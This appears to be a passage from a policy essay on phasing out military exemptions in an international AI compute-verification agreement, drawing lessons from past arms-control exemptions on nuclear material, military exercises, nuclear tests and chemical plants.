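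The leading state may not want to start the schedule at all. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the weaker state could offer it concessions. An exemption agreement might give the leader an extra year before its first cut, but its rival would then face the larger secret programme for longer.

The schedule needn't collapse if a state breaks the rules. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a violator could rebuild trust by temporarily accepting more intrusive inspections. The agreement could require a state caught with extra chips at one exempt site to open the next two immediately.

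### Old secrets and last-minute work

When an exemption ends, the site may still contain years of secret models, data and records. Letting inspectors examine all of it would mean the exemption had only delayed disclosure, and an army that expected permanent secrecy would have been better off without the agreement. But if the army may remove everything first, it can also remove the evidence of a forbidden run.

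One answer is to check the exempt period only for breaches of the agreement. During the exemption, the state would regularly seal records of its computing. It would have to start on the first day, because otherwise it could invent the early records later. When the site opened to verification, a closed computer that both sides trusted would examine the records and report only whether any training run had exceeded the limit. If the technology for this isn't ready when the exemptions begin, the Verifier may have to accept never knowing what happened in those years.

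Harack and colleagues also suggest that an agreement could require states to publish sealed algorithms after a few years, once competitors have probably caught up, and sooner for very large models. An army might accept this for ordinary training methods but not for a model that contained its war plans. The states should decide before the first exemption which old work they will eventually have to publish, since either side would resist adding the requirement later.

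A known end date also gives the army a reason to finish sensitive work early, much as states have hurried to test nuclear weapons before test bans took effect. The invented state could use all 50,000 exempt chips during the last 77 days of the first year to complete a run equivalent to the yardstick just as the first two sites opened. To meet the deadline, it might take risks with an untested model that it would otherwise have avoided.

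Smaller steps would help, because the army would have less reason to rush work through before each cut. If the state cut its allowance by about 6% every month instead, it would still reach 5,000 H100-equivalents in three years. For whole sites, the rival could wait until 30 days beforehand to announce which ones it had chosen. The army would know that two of its five sites were about to open, but it couldn't plan a year's work around losing any particular one.

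A monthly limit on computation at exempt sites would also restrain a last-minute rush. It would have to apply from the beginning, since a limit introduced shortly before the deadline would make the rush happen earlier. If an army had a legitimate job that it couldn't finish in time, it might get a single extension in return for an extra check on that job. That would remove one excuse for hurrying, but states would presumably ask for the extension whether they needed it or not.

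### Starting with frontier laboratories

The ordinary checks could begin at the companies that train the largest models and reach the exempt military sites last. Petrie and colleagues expect commercial demand for better security, along with American export controls, to drive early work on the components of their device. Aarne and Petrie say that data centres that train and test advanced models could use the finished devices, and that government and even military development sites could add them too. If only a few devices were available, those devices could test finished models instead of monitoring whole training runs.

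This order would give engineers time to find faults at sites where a leak would expose a company's secrets rather than an army's. Both armies could also watch the devices at work before accepting them. The MIRI draft sketches a similarly gradual way an agreement might develop. The United States and China would first track chips and exchange limited declarations. They would then disclose the locations and capacities of some data centres in confidence, and test their checks before the main limits took effect.

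A roll-out like this leaves the most sensitive compute unchecked the longest. Aarne and Petrie warn that if only some data centres have the devices, a developer who wants to break the rules can move to chips without them. An exempt military site would be especially attractive to a laboratory facing new checks, so the two states would need to fix the size of the exempt sites and start watching their gates before checks began at the laboratories.

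## Whether past agreements tightened as planned

The invented state promises to cut its exempt allowance from 5% of its compute to 0.5% in three years. Governments have often begun an agreement with a large exemption and hoped to shrink it later. Four such agreements covered military exercises, nuclear tests, ordinary chemical plants and small stocks of nuclear material. All four became stricter in some way, but only the chemical agreement set a date for the change at the start.

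### Small stocks of nuclear material

Many states that accept IAEA safeguards have hardly any nuclear material to inspect. In 1974 the Agency introduced a Small Quantities Protocol for them. The protocol is added to a state's safeguards agreement and suspends most of the detailed procedures. A state qualified if its stocks stayed below certain limits, such as ten tonnes of natural uranium, and it had no nuclear material in a facility such as a reactor.

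The suspended procedures included the ones the Agency needed to check whether a state qualified. A state with the protocol didn't have to send the Agency an initial report on its nuclear material, and the Agency couldn't carry out its usual inspections there. According to VCDNP (2022), the Agency first officially noted the problem in its safeguards report for 2003. By 2005 the protocol was in force with 76 states (IAEA, 2005).

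The IAEA's Board of Governors concluded that the protocol was too easy to qualify for and suspended too much. On 20 September 2005, as part of a wider effort to strengthen safeguards, it chose to revise the protocol instead of abolishing it. IAEA's *The Standard Text of Safeguards Agreements* (2006) sets out the new terms. States have to report their nuclear material, accept inspections and tell the Agency as soon as they decide to build a nuclear facility. A state that has a facility or plans one can't use the protocol.

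The revision came only after 31 years, and it didn't reach every state. The Board could refuse to approve new protocols on the old terms, but states that already had one kept it until they agreed to a change. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reported that 15 states still had the original text that year. The Agency could draw safeguards conclusions for the other 175 states in 2024, but not for those 15.

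An AI agreement could avoid both problems. Stricter terms could replace the old ones at every exempt site after, say, a year, whether or not the state had signed anything new. The agreement could also require a chip count even at exempt sites.

### Military exercises in Europe

During the Cold War, each side worried that the other might disguise an attack as an exercise. In the *Helsinki Final Act* (1975) of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe, 35 states from both blocs and the neutral countries promised to give 21 days' notice of any exercise with more than 25,000 troops. Smaller exercises were exempt, as were most in the Soviet interior, because a state that extended beyond Europe only had to report exercises within 250 kilometres of its European frontiers. Notification was voluntary. Experience with it "could lead to developing and enlarging measures", but the Act set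 no date or target.

The next step came 11 years later, when CSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference* (1986) lowered the threshold to 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, doubled the notice to 42 days and covered all of Europe. It also let any participating state demand an inspection, which the host couldn't refuse unless it had already received its quota of inspections for the year. The negotiations lasted more than two and a half years, and a substantial result became likely only in late summer 1986, when the Soviet Union said it would accept on-site inspection.

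Six years later, the Vienna Document of 1992 (text on the Federation of American Scientists website) lowered the notification threshold again, to 9,000 troops or 250 tanks. States only had to invite observers to exercises with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, so the smallest notifiable exercises could still take place without observers.

The troop threshold fell by 64% in the 17 years from Helsinki to Vienna, but armies were shrinking too. According to a 2010 article by the OSCE, the CSCE's successor, the lower thresholds for observers in 1992 partly reflected smaller forces. By 2010 exercises normally fell below the threshold for notification. The dangerous deployments before the August 2008 war between Russia and Georgia had not required either side to invite observers. Similarly, a fixed limit on exempt chips would become less effective as better algorithms made each chip more useful.

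The same thing happened in February 2022, shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania used the Vienna Document to ask Belarus about an exercise with Russian forces on its territory. Belarus replied that the exercise was below the reporting threshold, according to the encyclopedia article *Vienna Document*.

The current version, from 2011, calls for the states to reissue the document at least every five years, according to the OSCE, but they were still using the 2011 text in June 2025. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023) reported that Russia had suspended verification visits in January 2022 and confirmed in March 2023 that it was no longer supplying data on its forces. In a statement published by OSCE (2025), Russia argued that its data would reach states that weren't complying themselves. The OSCE's secretary general proposed modernising the document in June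 2026, according to Vindobona's *OSCE Security Conference in Vienna Seeks New Approaches to Arms Control* (2026). A review clause doesn't guarantee an update if every state must agree to the new text.

The Stockholm document also exempted secret places, and this is its closest parallel to an exemption for AI sites. Inspectors could survey the area they had chosen, except for places that were normally closed, defence installations, and military vehicles, ships and aircraft. The number and extent of these restricted areas were supposed to be "as limited as possible", but inspectors had no way to measure this.

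A more useful part of the rule barred states from declaring an area restricted if a notifiable exercise could take place there, except for certain installations, which were supposed to be as small as possible. The AI equivalent would be to deny an exemption to any site large enough for a forbidden training run.

The exemption for sensitive sites didn't shrink along with the troop thresholds. The 1992 text kept the 1986 wording, under which hosts didn't have to show observers "restricted locations, installations or defence sites". In 2010, each state still had to accept only three inspections a year. According to the OSCE article, states rushed to use this quota early in the year, leaving no inspections for later. An AI agreement with several members could reserve some inspections for each half of the year.

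### Nuclear tests

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were trying to ban all nuclear tests. Seismographs couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the ban would need inspections. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, and Washington wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept. Neither came from a seismologist, as Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*.

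The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the proposed treaty's wording, and the talks failed. The treaty they signed that August instead banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests, the only kind that would have needed intrusive inspections.

The treaty put no limit on the number or size of underground tests. The two countries had carried out about 570 nuclear tests by the end of 1963, most of them above ground. They carried out about 1,180 more before the Soviet Union stopped in 1990 and the United States in 1992. The treaty kept a great deal of radioactive fallout out of the air, but it didn't slow testing, which moved underground. Training runs might similarly move to exempt data centres if an agreement let a state exempt as many chips as it liked.

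In the 1963 text, the parties declared that they wanted a permanent ban on all tests, again without setting a date. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Even that modest treaty didn't enter into force until 1990, after the two countries had negotiated a new protocol that allowed measurements at the test site.

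The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty followed in 1996, 33 years after the first treaty. By then both countries had stopped testing, so they were giving up an exemption they no longer used. Daley notes that an international Group of Scientific Experts had spent two decades developing and testing ideas that went into the treaty's verification system.

The comprehensive ban still isn't in force in 2026. It needs ratification by 44 named countries, and eight of them hadn't ratified it when Baker wrote in 2023. Russia withdrew its ratification later that year, which made nine.

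### Ordinary chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention also covers commercial plants that make none of the chemicals on its lists, because some of these plants could switch to making weapons. States must declare sites that produce more than 200 tonnes a year of unlisted organic chemicals. They must also declare any site with a plant that makes more than 30 tonnes a year of an unlisted organic chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, elements common in chemical weapons.

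States had to declare these plants from the beginning, but Part IX of the treaty's Verification Annex scheduled inspections to start only at the beginning of the fourth year after the treaty entered into force. The members could decide otherwise at their regular meeting in the third year, and the head of the OPCW had to prepare a report for that meeting on experience with inspections of plants that handled listed chemicals. The treaty entered into force in April 1997. The members didn't postpone the inspections, which began in 2000 and continue today.

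A government that wanted more time would have had to persuade the other members to postpone the inspections, because it couldn't block them by refusing to agree to something new. Of the rules in the four cases, this seems the best to copy.

Still, the step was fairly limited. Sites that make only explosives or hydrocarbons stayed exempt, as did sites below the size thresholds. The treaty also caps the number of inspections a state must accept each year at its unlisted plants and those handling Schedule 3 chemicals, the least restricted of the listed ones. The cap is three plus 5% of the declared sites, up to a maximum of 20. A state with 1,000 declared sites can therefore receive at most 20 of these inspections a year, which leaves at least 98% of the sites without one.

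That would be much too infrequent for an exempt AI site, whose operators could finish a forbidden run and dispose of the evidence between visits. A schedule for opening a site to inspection should also specify how often inspectors will come.

### Dates, triggers and new bargains

| Agreement | First exemption | Later step | Time taken | What stayed exempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Quantities Protocol | Most safeguards procedures, 1974 | Stricter text, 2005 | 31 years | Some procedures for all holders; most procedures for the 15 states with the old text in 2024 |
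| European exercises | Up to 25,000 troops, 1975 | Thresholds of 13,000 troops in 1986 and 9,000 in 1992 | 11 years, then 6 | Smaller exercises and restricted places |
| Nuclear tests | All underground tests, 1963 | 150-kiloton limit signed in 1974; full ban opened for signature in 1996 | 11 years, then 22 | Smaller underground tests, since the full ban isn't in force |
| Other chemical plants | No routine inspections at first, 1997 | Inspections from 2000 | 3 years | Small plants, and sites making only explosives or hydrocarbons |

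The chemical inspections were the only step with a date in the first text, and they were also the quickest. That is not enough to show that dates make exemptions shrink quickly, because the governments had already agreed in detail on what the inspectors would do, and the secrets at stake were mostly commercial. The governments may have been willing to set a date because they already expected to accept the inspections.

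India's separation plan similarly gave dates for opening eight reactors but none for the eight that India kept closed. Neither example shows a government revealing a military secret because a date set years earlier had arrived, which is what the invented state's army would have to do.

Under the Small Quantities Protocol, the suspension ended automatically if a state's stocks grew beyond the limits or it put nuclear material in a facility. An AI exemption could similarly lapse when a site outgrew its declared size. The old protocol relied heavily on states to report that they no longer qualified, but for an AI site, gate records and power meters could give the Verifier its own evidence.

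All the other steps needed a new bargain, which the parties struck when a government changed its mind, armies shrank, or the exempt activity had lost much of its value. Negotiators cannot schedule any of these changes in advance.

### Whether a partial deal helps or delays a full one

Baker recommends starting with a limited verification system for AI and closing its gaps later. His main evidence is that all the strongest nuclear verification systems followed weaker ones. Inspectors began with research reactors and later covered all the nuclear facilities in a state. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of their intermediate-range missiles before accepting inspections of their long-range missiles, where more was at stake. A small system lets governments find out that inspections are tolerable, and it creates laws and an organisation that they can expand.

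Europe's rules on military exercises fit this account well. In 11 years, states went from giving voluntary notice of exercises to accepting inspections they couldn't refuse, and the first Vienna Document, in 1990, added an annual exchange of information on military forces. The Small Quantities Protocol may have helped in another way, because it let countries with almost no uranium join the nuclear safeguards system without much paperwork.

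But Baker's pattern is based on systems that became strong, so it doesn't show how many weak systems stayed weak. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing international verification system. Daley attributes this partly to the difficulty of telling weapons work from legitimate biology, and partly to disputes over commercial confidentiality, research on biological defence and export controls. AI chips pose similar problems.

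Failure, as well as trust, can lead governments to strengthen a weak system. Baker reports that governments strengthened nuclear safeguards because Iraq had nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections. The inspectors had concentrated on facilities that Iraq declared. If an AI agreement tightened only after a similar failure, the other side might already have trained the model that the agreement was meant to prevent.

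The opposite worry is that a partial deal satisfies the people who were pressing for a complete one. The 1963 treaty is the best evidence for this among the four cases. Fallout had alarmed the public, and moving the tests underground removed most of the fallout. The exemption for underground tests let the weapons laboratories continue their work, so they had a strong reason to defend it. A military AI programme with its own exempt buildings, staff and budget would probably defend its exemption too.

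We can't know whether the two governments would have settled on five inspections in 1963 if no partial treaty had been available. They disagreed about more than the number, so they might well have kept testing in the atmosphere instead. In that case, the partial treaty was a real gain and didn't delay a full agreement. But if a full agreement had been close, the partial treaty may have delayed it by decades.

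I don't think the four cases favour either view in general, but they suggest that a partial deal is less risky if the exempt activity has a cap. After 1963 the superpowers could test underground as often as they liked. The invented state can't go above 50,000 exempt H100-equivalents, so a delay in tightening wouldn't let it add secret chips beyond that limit.

Daley describes another way tightening can stall. If a government restricts access because it fears spying, the other side remains unsure whether it is complying. Opponents of the deal can then use this uncertainty to demand stricter proof, which requires more access and revives the fear of spying. He recommends that the two sides test verification methods together before their positions harden, in short cycles rather than over two decades. Each cut in the exemptions could follow a joint test. The tests would make it harder to invent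 a technical objection just before a cut was due, though they wouldn't settle how much uncertainty is acceptable.

### How much four cases can tell us

Four agreements are too few to estimate a success rate, and only one of them provides a test of a step scheduled for a set date. A single success would be weak evidence that such steps are reliable, because a method that works half the time would have a 50% chance of succeeding in one trial.

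The cases aren't independent, either. The Stockholm document, the protocol that brought the 150-kiloton limit into force, the 1992 Vienna Document, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the comprehensive test ban all date from between 1986 and 1996, and the end of the Cold War helps explain most of them. They may show that exemptions shrink when rivals become friendlier, which is little help to two states that expect to stay rivals. European arms control has since moved in the other direction.

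These agreements also covered things that are easier to observe than computing. An explosion shakes the ground, and thousands of moving troops are hard to hide, but exempt chips look the same from outside whatever they are running. The nuclear material covered by the Small Quantities Protocol is more like chips because a small stock is easy to hide, and that exemption took the longest to tighten.

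AI also changes much faster. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months. If that continues and the invented state's allowance never falls, a run equivalent to the yardstick would take about ten days after three years, the length of the chemical delay, down from 231 days at the start. The quickest step that nobody had scheduled, from Stockholm to Vienna, took six years, and by then the run would take about 11 hours. Even a much slower trend would leave little time to negotiate a new agreement.

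Daley adds that what rivals stand to gain differs between AI and nuclear weapons. Some nuclear agreements relied partly on both sides accepting that they were roughly equal and could destroy each other. But if a lead in AI might become permanent, the leading state has less reason to accept monitoring or to give up its exempt sites on the agreed date.
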